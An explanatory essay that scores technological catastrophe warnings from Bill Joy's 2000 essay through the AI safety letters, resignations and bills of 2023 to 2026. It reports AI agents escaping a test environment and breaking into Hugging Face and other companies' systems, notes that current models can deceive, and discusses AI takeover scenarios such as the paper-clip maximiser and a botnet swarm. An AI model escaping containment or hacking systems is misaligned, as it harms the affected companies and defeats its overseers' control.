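# Warnings of Technological Catastrophe since Bill Joy's 2000 Essay, and How Accurate They Have Been

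## What Bill Joy predicted, and how a warning can be scored

A technological warning is a public claim that a technology will or may cause serious harm. Scientists and engineers have issued such warnings since the middle of the twentieth century, often about technologies they helped to build. The best-known early ones concerned nuclear weapons, and from 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* carried a Doomsday Clock on its cover. In April 2000 Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn’t need us* (Joy, 2000) as a cover story in *Wired*. He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules), which companies were developing for sale, could cause human extinction. Warnings like his have since become common, especially about artificial intelligence.

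Critics also speak of a "dystopia industry", meaning the people, organisations, media and firms that they believe profit from frightening accounts of technology. That charge is about motives and money, and it doesn't settle whether the warnings are accurate. Sellers of smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but the danger is real. To judge a warning's accuracy, we need to know what was predicted and what would count as the prediction failing. Joy's essay is a useful first case because it contains both precise, dated forecasts and sweeping, undated ones.

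### Joy's argument

Joy was a technologist who had led the design of Berkeley Unix, an operating system that became a standard in universities, and had worked on the Java programming language. Dixon (2000) reports in *Manifest Technology* that Fortune had called him "The Edison of the Internet" and that, after the essay, he spoke or wrote about its subject at least once a week.

Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which predicted that humans would merge with their machines. The book quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. The passage described people becoming so dependent on machines' decisions that switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Joy called Kaczynski's acts murderous but thought his reasoning needed an answer.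 He found a similar picture in the work of Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who expected robot industries in a free market to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. The computer designer Danny Hillis was calmer and told Joy that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

Joy's argument starts from the ability he saw in the products of all three technologies to copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a single replicating thing can become many. He knew the problem from computer networks, where runaway copying at worst disables machines or brings down a service, but he expected far worse in the physical world. With genetic engineering, he feared a "White Plague", named after a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist releases a disease that kills selectively. With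 nanotechnology, he feared grey goo, hypothetical self-replicating nanomachines that spread out of control and consume living matter. These would result from work on "assemblers", hypothetical molecular machines that the engineer Eric Drexler had described in the 1980s and that could build almost any product cheaply. With robotics, he feared that an intelligent robot could make improved copies of itself and so found a species that would displace ours.

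Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large programmes. Joy thought the new technologies would require neither large facilities nor rare materials, so individuals and small groups could cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". The idea fits the plague scenario best and is hardly relevant to the robot scenario, since in Moravec's version a whole economy displaces people without anyone intending harm.

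Joy added that companies, rather than government laboratories, were now driving the work, under commercial pressure to continue. "There is no profit in publicizing the dangers," he wrote, which is nearly the opposite of the later charge about a dystopia industry. The Register's news summary of the essay, *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, pointed to an exception, remarking that sellers of virus software "thrive on scares".

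Joy considered leaving Earth, but objected that most people would stay behind and that those who left might take the problem with them. He then considered defensive shields, citing the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke had dismissed the national version of that plan as nonsense. Drexler had proposed an "active shield" against dangerous replicators, a sort of immune system for the biosphere. Joy replied that such a system could develop the equivalent of an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere itself. He said much less about robotics and genetic engineering, asserting that nobody could build shields against them "in the time frame of interest" and that the side effects of trying would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom partly agreed. In *Existential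 Risks* (2002), he judged a destructive nanomachine considerably easier to develop than a defence against it, and expected a period of vulnerability in between.

Joy's remaining option was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally, followed by the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. By his account, the United States had seen that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so a country that develops them is arming its future enemies. He thought the same logic held for the new technologies. He conceded that the comparison is weak in one respect, because genetics, nanotechnology and robotics do not divide neatly into military and civilian work. Inspectors would have to enter commercial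 laboratories on an unprecedented scale, compromising privacy and trade secrets. He proposed new protections for intellectual property and an oath for scientists, with a duty to blow the whistle. The Register doubted that the inspection regime was practical, and other replies, many of them sharper, followed within weeks.

### The claims with dates and the claims without

Joy attached a deadline to five claims about what people would be able to build.

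| Claim | Joy's wording | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular electronics, with single molecules as circuit elements, matures and becomes "enormously lucrative" | "should" | "within this decade", so about 2010 |
| The enabling breakthrough to molecular assemblers | "quite likely" | "within the next 20 years", so 2020 |
| Computing improves at the rate of Moore's law or faster | "should be able to" | another 30 years, so 2030 |
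| Machines, in quantity, a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 | "likely to be able to build" | 2030 |
| An intelligent robot | "seem to make it possible" | 2030 |

Moore's law is the observation that semiconductor technology improves exponentially. A millionfold gain is about twenty doublings, which over thirty years means one every eighteen months, so Joy's forecast of a millionfold gain in computing power restates his forecast about Moore's law. Until 1999 Joy had expected progress in chips to reach physical limits around 2010, and physicists had persuaded him that nanotechnology might never work, or at least not soon. Then the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics had become practical, and he changed his mind about both. All five forecasts depend on this news, so they amount to far fewer than five independent tests of Joy's judgement.

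The wording also makes the prediction hard to score, because Joy can still say that an intelligent robot was possible even if none exists at the end of 2030. His claim leaps from computing power to intelligence, although he wrote that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine.

Joy gave dates for what engineers would be able to make, but not for any of the harms he expected to follow. He wrote that the "last chance to assert control", which he also called the fail-safe point, "is rapidly approaching", and that a breakthrough to wild self-replication "could come suddenly". Once an intelligent robot exists, he wrote, a robot species is "only a small step" away. He also thought an arms race in the new technologies was easy to imagine and would be very hard to end.

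### Where the 30 per cent came from

Joy relied on two other people for the odds of extinction. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Joy also reported that the Canadian philosopher John Leslie had concluded that the risk of human extinction was at least 30 per cent. Joy's sentence includes no time span, and the number is close to meaningless without one, because a 30 per cent risk by 2030 would be an emergency while the same risk spread over a million years would be very good news.

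Leslie's estimate covered five centuries. The engineer Ronald Bracewell, reviewing Leslie's book *The End of the World* in *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996), quoted him as calling the probability of avoiding extinction for that long "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 per cent". Joy's "at least 30 percent" restates this fairly as a risk of extinction, though it sounds alarming where Leslie's wording was encouraging. If the danger were the same every year, which Leslie did not claim, a 30 per cent risk over five hundred years would be about 7 per cent per century and about 2 per cent over the thirty years that Joy's own forecasts covered.

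Leslie's estimate also covered a broader range of dangers, including nuclear war, loss of the ozone layer, asteroids and exploding stars alongside the technologies that worried Joy. Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, thought grey goo was probably another two or three centuries away, whereas Joy expected the breakthrough to assemblers within two decades.

Most of the 30 per cent came from the doomsday argument, which the cosmologist Brandon Carter devised in the 1980s, rather than from the dangers themselves. If humanity dies out soon, people alive today are fairly ordinary in the order of human births, because roughly one in ten of all humans born so far is alive now. If humanity instead survives and fills the galaxy, perhaps one human in 10,000, or far fewer, will have lived when we do, and our position is a strange coincidence. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the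 light of evidence, multiplies the prior odds of a hypothesis by the ratio of how probable the evidence is under that hypothesis to how probable it is under its rival. Here the ratio is 1/10 to 1/10,000, or 1,000 to one in favour of early extinction. Applied mechanically, the theorem turns a prior risk of 5 per cent into about 98 per cent.

Leslie did not go that far. In his article he raised his estimate of the risk from 5 per cent to 40. He gave the philosopher Quentin Smith a lower figure, which Smith (1998) reported in a note in *John Leslie, The End Of The World*. Leslie put the risk at 5 per cent from the hazards themselves and 30 per cent after the doomsday argument, which multiplies the odds by about eight. He went no higher because he thought the universe might well be indeterministic, and he called the 5 per cent a "guesstimate". Joy's endnote leaves the opposite impression, that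 the risk is 30 per cent before the doomsday argument and higher after it. Bracewell complained that after so much technical discussion of risk Leslie had merely reported what he felt inclined to say.

### Four outcomes

A warning and a harm can combine in four ways.

| | The harm came | The harm did not come, or was far smaller than claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody warned | True alarm | False alarm |
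| Nobody warned, or experts gave reassurance | Missed harm | Correct reassurance |

The table gives two success rates, which people often treat as one. The first is the share of warnings that came true, or true alarms divided by all alarms. The second is the share of harms that somebody foresaw, or true alarms divided by all harms. A society that warned of everything could do well on the second and badly on the first. Critics who collect failed prophecies and campaigners who collect ignored ones each fill only one cell of the table, which is not enough to calculate either rate. Correct reassurances are the hardest to count, because few people record that a disaster nobody expected did not occur.

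Some real cases do not fit into one cell of the table. When a person warns, nobody acts, and the harm arrives, the case counts as a true alarm for the person who warned and also as a missed harm for the authorities who ignored the warning. A self-defeating warning fails to come true because people acted on it, so it looks like a false alarm. Telling the two apart requires evidence about what people did and what would have happened otherwise. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, note that an overestimate of a danger can prompt efforts that make the danger smaller. They therefore read published estimates as assuming business as usual, with people about as committed to prevention as they were when the estimate appeared.

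A warning can be reasonable even if it turns out to be false. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Joy reports that a revised calculation put the chance at three in a million, and that the physicist Edward Teller later ruled it out. Bostrom counts this as a real existential risk at the time, even though the outcome was physically impossible, because people have to make decisions based on what they know. The alarm was still false, so whether a warning was reasonable should be scored separately from whether it came true.

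### Capability, harm, extinction

Joy's essay mixes three kinds of forecast that need different evidence. A forecast of capability is about what people will be able to make, such as an assembler, and an observer can check it by looking for a working example. A forecast of harm is about what the technology will do to people, and checking it requires counting deaths or losses and showing what caused them. The third kind is a forecast of human extinction. Bostrom's broader term, existential risk, also covers outcomes that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life originating on Earth. He distinguishes these terminal outcomes from endurable ones, such as a conventional world war, from which humanity could recover.

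For any one technology, each level depends on the one before it. Grey goo cannot kill anybody unless someone first builds a replicator, so extinction by that route can be no more probable than the harm, and the harm can be no more probable than the capability. If the capability is late, the harm is late as well. However, reaching one level does not show that the next will follow. A working assembler would show that Joy was right about assemblers, but not that they destroy the biosphere.

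Scoring fails for warnings of human extinction. Rowe and Beard quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that theories about the end of the world are open to experimental verification only once. Anyone who looks back over the record will find that humanity has survived, whether the risk was tiny or large, so survival by itself is weak evidence that a warning of extinction was wrong. People can instead score predictions about the capabilities and smaller harms that would have to come first.

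### Event, date, probability

To be scoreable, a warning needs an event that outsiders can recognise, a date by which it is to happen, and a probability. Take Joy's statement that the breakthrough to wild self-replication in robotics, genetic engineering or nanotechnology "could come suddenly". It has none of the three. "Could" is compatible with any probability above zero, there is no deadline, and two observers might disagree for years about whether some escaped laboratory strain was "wild". A scoreable version might read:

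> There is a 10 per cent probability that an engineered organism or machine that copies itself outside the laboratory will have killed at least 1,000 people by 31 December 2030, as determined by the World Health Organization or an official government inquiry.

Joy gave no number, so the one used here is only an illustration. The rewritten sentence is narrower and less vivid than his, but it can be proved wrong. It is also a forecast of a harm. If the deaths were replaced with a replicator spreading over a hundred square kilometres, it would be a forecast of a capability, with a different and presumably higher probability.

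Even when a warning gives a probability, a single result is weak evidence of the forecaster's accuracy. An event with a 10 per cent probability should happen one time in ten, so the forecast could be right whether or not the event happens. Testing calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, takes many forecasts.

Words can express probabilities if people agree on their meaning beforehand. Rowe and Beard describe the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very unlikely" means at most 10 per cent. Joy used no such scale, so reading his "quite likely" as two chances in three is only a sensible guess.

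Rowe and Beard warn that precise probabilities for unprecedented events breed overconfidence, and that a bad estimate can do more damage than none. They also point out that raising awareness or ranking dangers requires less accuracy than prediction, and that an estimate made for one purpose misleads when readers use it for another. Joy could fairly argue that he needed less accuracy, because he said he hoped to start a larger discussion. But he also asked scientists to give up whole lines of research, and he rejected shields because he thought they could not be ready in time. That argument depends on how soon the dangers arrive. If assemblers were two or three centuries away, as Leslie supposed, there would be far more time to work on a defence.

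## How warnings spread from 2000 to 2026

Joy said he wanted a larger discussion, and one began within weeks. The most careful early critics agreed that the dangers were worth worrying about, but disputed his view that giving up the research was the only way to contain them.

### The first replies

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, answered Joy on 13 April 2000 in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. They wrote that Joy could clearly see a technological juggernaut but could not see any controls on it, because he looked at technology apart from society. Their example was nuclear power. Futurists in the 1950s expected a small reactor in every home, which sounds plausible if one considers only that reactors were getting smaller and cheaper. Protesters, regulators, worried neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl,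 and non-proliferation treaties then greatly slowed the industry. Brown and Duguid saw something similar happening to genetically modified crops. That industry had seemed unstoppable a year earlier, but now it faced consumer boycotts, and Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds.

Brown and Duguid also thought Joy skipped steps. They wrote that futurologists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if everything after the first step were trivial, and that Joy had jumped this way from replicating peptides (short chains of amino acids) to a robot species. In a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they noted that nuclear experts in 1974 were still predicting some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century; the actual number was about 100.

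The nuclear example supports Joy's critics less than it seems to, because part of the control came only after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, when neighbours objected. Joy feared self-replicating technologies, with which a first accident might leave no chance to add controls afterwards. Brown and Duguid replied in 2001 that anything self-replicating depends on a material environment, which limits how far it can spread.

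Their own forecasts had mixed success. They thought useful nanotechnology was probably decades away, which was a fair guess. They were also reassuring about AI, but they misjudged it. They thought that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's language and common sense. Machine learning is now the basis of the AI industry, and chatbots converse fluently.

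Brown and Duguid ended with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation, and H. G. Wells, who expected technology to crush society. They argued that both men helped prevent the futures they predicted. That would make the warnings self-defeating, but Brown and Duguid gave no example of anyone who farmed or governed differently because of either man. They feared that Joy's warning would do the opposite, "unintentionally disarming" society with a sense of inescapable gloom.

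Ray Kurzweil, whose book had first alarmed Joy, replied in October 2000 with *Promise and Peril*. He argued that the technologies were inevitable and that the right response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. He thought broad bans would drive the work underground, and in MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* he called relinquishing technological advancement "economic suicide". But he accepted relinquishment "at the right level". His example, in a passage that the Foresight Institute reproduces, was the institute's proposed guideline that nanotechnologists agree not to build things that can replicate in the natural environment.

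Kurzweil's version is much easier to defend than Joy's because it forbids one kind of product and leaves the rest of the field open. It works only where the dangerous product can be described in advance, which is fairly easy for a machine that replicates in the wild but not for an AI system that is too intelligent.

*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a harsher reply, called Joy's plan "a utopian fantasy". It argued that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect, so they could hardly expect to stop every company and hidden group from working on the new technologies. George Gilder, at whose conference Joy had met Kurzweil, and Richard Vigilante objected in *The American Spectator* in 2001 that relinquishment was a new argument for state control of science and business. Joy said that year that the technology business had hardly responded.

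### From an essay to a field of study

Joy had listed three technologies. In a 2002 paper, Nick Bostrom instead defined a class of outcomes, existential risks, which let people study asteroids, engineered diseases and AI under one heading. People usually make technologies safe by trial and error, but Bostrom argued that precautions have to come first when an error could end humanity, because nobody would be left to learn from it. Later warnings rely on this argument more than any other. The astronomer Martin Rees brought a similar message to a wider public with a book in 2003 and a bet that a biological disaster would happen. In 2005 Oxford opened the Future of Humanity Institute with Bostrom as director.

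Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) narrowed the concern to AI. It argued that a system far more intelligent than humans could keep improving itself and, if its goals omitted human welfare, could destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing them. His best-known example is a machine that is told to make as many paper clips as possible and converts all available matter, including people, into them. The writer Mark O'Connell, who spent months with Bostrom's circle around 2015, recalled in The Irish Times that they were a small but vocal group and that AI was still basically an abstraction to most people. He did not believe the argument then and still doesn't, though he grants that these ideas are "no longer remotely fringe".

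Elon Musk recommended the book in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for research to make AI reliable and beneficial. Its signatories, who included Musk and Stephen Hawking, did not ask anyone to slow down. Musk gave the institute $10 million for grants on the letter's research agenda, and that summer it funded 37 projects. This was one of the clearest results of any step taken since Joy's essay, perhaps because a single donor could pay for what the signatories asked for.

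### Letters and statements, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published a far more demanding letter, which called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk signed again, along with many AI researchers. No leading company announced such a pause.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Signing committed them to little, since the statement specified no action, date or probability. That September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read it out in her State of the Union address and proposed an international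 panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change. The statement did not prompt the EU's AI Act, which the Commission had already proposed in 2021.

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that nobody can reliably choose an AI system's goals, because companies train these systems rather than design them in detail. They also argued that humanity gets only one attempt with a system powerful enough to win a conflict against it. They wanted an international halt to AI development.

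On 22 October the Future of Life Institute released a Statement on Superintelligence with more than 800 signatories, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The AI Safety Newsletter later counted over 50,000, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and right. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The proposed ban has no fixed end, so it goes well beyond the six-month pause proposed in 2023, though it covers only systems that did not yet exist.

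### The warnings of 2026

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a 38-page essay warning of a "real danger" of civilisation-scale damage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he called the coming transition "both turbulent and inevitable". In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

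A week later employees of the leading laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. They argued that if AI systems take over the work of building AI, capabilities may grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They added that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" the frontier (text reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The Decoder pointed out that they were asking for the ability to brake, not for a stop or a pause. That is less than the 2023 letter demanded, which may be why so many people who build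 these systems could sign.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). By the next day his post had over 115 million views. He told Axios that he had left two months before his shares would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026). According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he argued that researchers see the hazards but continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone. He did not accuse the laboratories of faking their safety work.

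An article in Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements from frontier laboratories since 2023, but this time a senior colleague who had stayed agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), put the risk of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent and said the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that these responses shocked him more than the resignation did. Unlike Joy's warnings of catastrophe, Hubinger's has a deadline and a probability, but it still can't be scored because it forecasts extinction.

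In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up AI development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-level access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on their pace, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

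Amodei also explained why he had thought the 2023 pause made little sense. The models of that time could not deceive or act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two to study them would be useful. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from systems too weak to overpower us will apply to one that can. Whether a slowdown would improve safety or mostly postpone the danger depends on whether those lessons carry over.

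### The same four themes

Warnings about nuclear weapons, nanotechnology, biology and AI share four themes, although the people who issued them wanted quite different things.

| | Nuclear weapons | Nanotechnology | Biology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider who warns | Oppenheimer, after building the bomb | Drexler, while promoting assemblers | Molecular biologists, early in gene-splicing research | Coxon, on resigning; Amodei, while building |
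| Atomic analogy | The original case | Joy's contrast between bombs and replicators | Joy's "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" | The 2023 extinction statement; reactor control rods |
| No second try | Ignition of the atmosphere | Grey goo | An engineered plague | A system that escapes control |
| Call to slow down | International control of atomic energy | Relinquishment | A voluntary moratorium in 1974 | Pause, prohibition or pacing |

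The nuclear column includes an exception, a warning that helped to speed a technology up. In a 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, Albert Einstein warned that Germany might build an atomic bomb and called for "watchfulness, and if necessary quick action". Brown and Duguid cite the letter as an early voice of doubt, but Roosevelt responded with a committee on uranium, an early step towards the American weapon. AI developers use the same reasoning when they say that a rival, or China, would otherwise build the technology first.

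The atomic analogy can also support opposite policies, because it doesn't settle whether AI is more like a reactor or a bomb. In November 2026 Amodei compared his proposed waiting periods for new AI models to the control rods in a reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A reactor is dangerous but useful, and engineers know how to regulate it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. Their press release, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, likens the proposed prison terms of up to 20 years to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

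Brown and Duguid noted that Oppenheimer did not need to raise public anxiety, because the nuclear age had begun with a terrifying explosion. Joy had to work harder to alarm people, because few knew what nanotechnology was. By contrast, Amodei and Coxon's audience already used the products and had read about the July attack.

Warnings about AI differ from earlier ones most in who gives them. Oppenheimer gave his warnings after the bomb existed, and Joy did not work in the three fields he wanted to restrain. Anthropic's leaders warn about a technology they are racing to build. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends this as a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts careful practices and its rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. He admits that staying in the lead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier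 Essay*, replies that better practices don't justify this acceleration if they are still inadequate. O'Connell suspects that talk of apocalypse helps the industry attract investment, though we can't test this by reading the warnings alone.

### What the warnings changed

A warning can precede a law without causing it. The evidence of a causal link is stronger if a document cites the warning or a decision-maker gives it as the reason for acting.

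The July letter meets that standard for wording and proposals. The think tank IFP opened a policy report with the letter and recommended, among many other things, that the United States use its dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them. On 4 September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called for initiatives to "pace the frontier", in a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). Amodei used the same phrase as his title and linked to the letter. The three state laws were already in force or enacted, so the letter did not produce them.

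Amodei's essay promptly prompted Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, to say that his company would also give evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk also endorsed the essay, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. The essay probably did not persuade Altman that pacing was needed, because he said pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In July he had already said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause training and that the industry might have to pace itself, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

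The breach makes most claims about what caused events in 2026 harder to support. In early September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to fast-track AI oversight bills, citing agents escaping controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In the week of Coxon's resignation, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety. A separate report in Fortune (2026) mentions his call next to Coxon's posts but doesn't link it to the resignation.

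Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill's central demand resembles the 2025 statement, though this is weaker evidence of influence than a citation would be. Sanders said he would rather be called an alarmist than be a grandfather "asleep at the wheel", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

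Those with the power to impose a slowdown mostly refused. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to Saunders (2026) in *AIPolitics 29*, House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium and said that safety was the companies' responsibility. Trump and several technology companies did sign a White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the end of September. Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but he did not say that his idea had influenced it.

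Since October, the clearest changes have come at Anthropic. On 30 November, Amodei announced that embedded evaluators had started work and that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier to help build its successors, except in safety work. Amodei asked Congress for a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days, along with risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

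Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) described the proposals' reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Some critics found them too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quoted Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI, who said that nothing in them would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agreed with much of the essay but said that Anthropic had so far backed only one federal bill, which would have overridden some state AI laws. In contrast, the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam objected that Amodei had said nothing about how to keep the regulators' own power in check.

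Congress has not yet enacted any of these proposals. The House's FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on the largest models, would bar states from setting their own rules for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, though one of its sponsors has said that more protective state laws would stand. State bills have had trouble too. In February the White House called a Utah bill on AI transparency "unfixable", and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 (Parekh, *AI*, 2026), but Trump can still veto the bills they pass.

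## The charge that alarm is an industry

Joy complained in Wired (2000) that the public had heard little about the risks of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because companies expected to make money from these technologies, while there was "no profit in publicizing the dangers". That is no longer true of AI. Philanthropists fund groups that study and publicise existential risk, non-profits pay YouTube creators to make videos about it, and Anthropic has raised tens of billions of dollars while warning about its own technology.

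Critics disagree about who profits from the alarm. Some think that donors paid for it, others that AI companies use it as advertising, and others that journalists and authors make a living from it. People often treat these as a single accusation, although the three partly contradict each other.

### Donors

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He meant a network of groups that a few billionaires fund through effective altruism, a movement that encourages donors to use data and reason to do the most good. Some of its members give priority to preventing human extinction. As Roytburg reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025), Sacks cited a survey in which 83 per cent of respondents in China and 39 per cent in the United States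 thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He attributed the gap to "propaganda money". The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, makes the milder charge that the debate about existential risk "did not arise organically".

Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*. In Techdirt's *2023*, she counted half a billion dollars in grants since 2014, mainly from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz. She left out grants for near-term concerns such as jobs, privacy and disinformation. A year later, in Techdirt's *2024*, she put the total at $1.6 billion. Roytburg gives it as more than $1 billion.

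About nine-tenths of the $1.6 billion consists of roughly $780 million from Open Philanthropy and $665 million from a cryptocurrency gift that the Future of Life Institute converted. The Open Philanthropy money falls under three grant headings. Two of them refer to global catastrophic risks in general, but Weiss-Blatt treats all three as funding for AI safety groups.

Her figure is a reasonable rough measure of what the field has received, but a poor measure of what anyone has spent on frightening the public. The institute can spread its windfall over many years. Much of Open Philanthropy's money pays for research. Its grant list, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes $4.1 million for Epoch, which collects data on AI trends, and $775,000 for a laboratory at Berkeley. Research can produce reassuring results as well as alarming ones, but it can still tilt a debate if funders favour people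 who already share their worries. Weiss-Blatt quotes a report on the AI safety movement's mistakes that makes this complaint about the movement's jobs and grants.

The advocacy group Bull Moose Project has since published a far larger number in *The $43 Billion Machine*. According to a New York Post article reposted on Bubbles, donors had spent $5.9 billion of that sum and publicly pledged the other $37.8 billion. So donors have yet to hand over about 86 per cent of the total.

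Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that AI has "enormous potential" and poses unprecedented risks, and that it supports nonpartisan work to manage them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told her that Weiss-Blatt's map shows hundreds of separate groups that share a vocabulary but don't necessarily coordinate. He added that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the billionaires' main concerns.

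Adelstein's last point is the best reply to Sacks. If donors had manufactured the public's distrust, we would expect the public to fear what the donors fear. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk last among potential concerns about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Marketers have some interest in reporting that a message hasn't got through yet, but the finding is hard to reconcile with a successful propaganda campaign.

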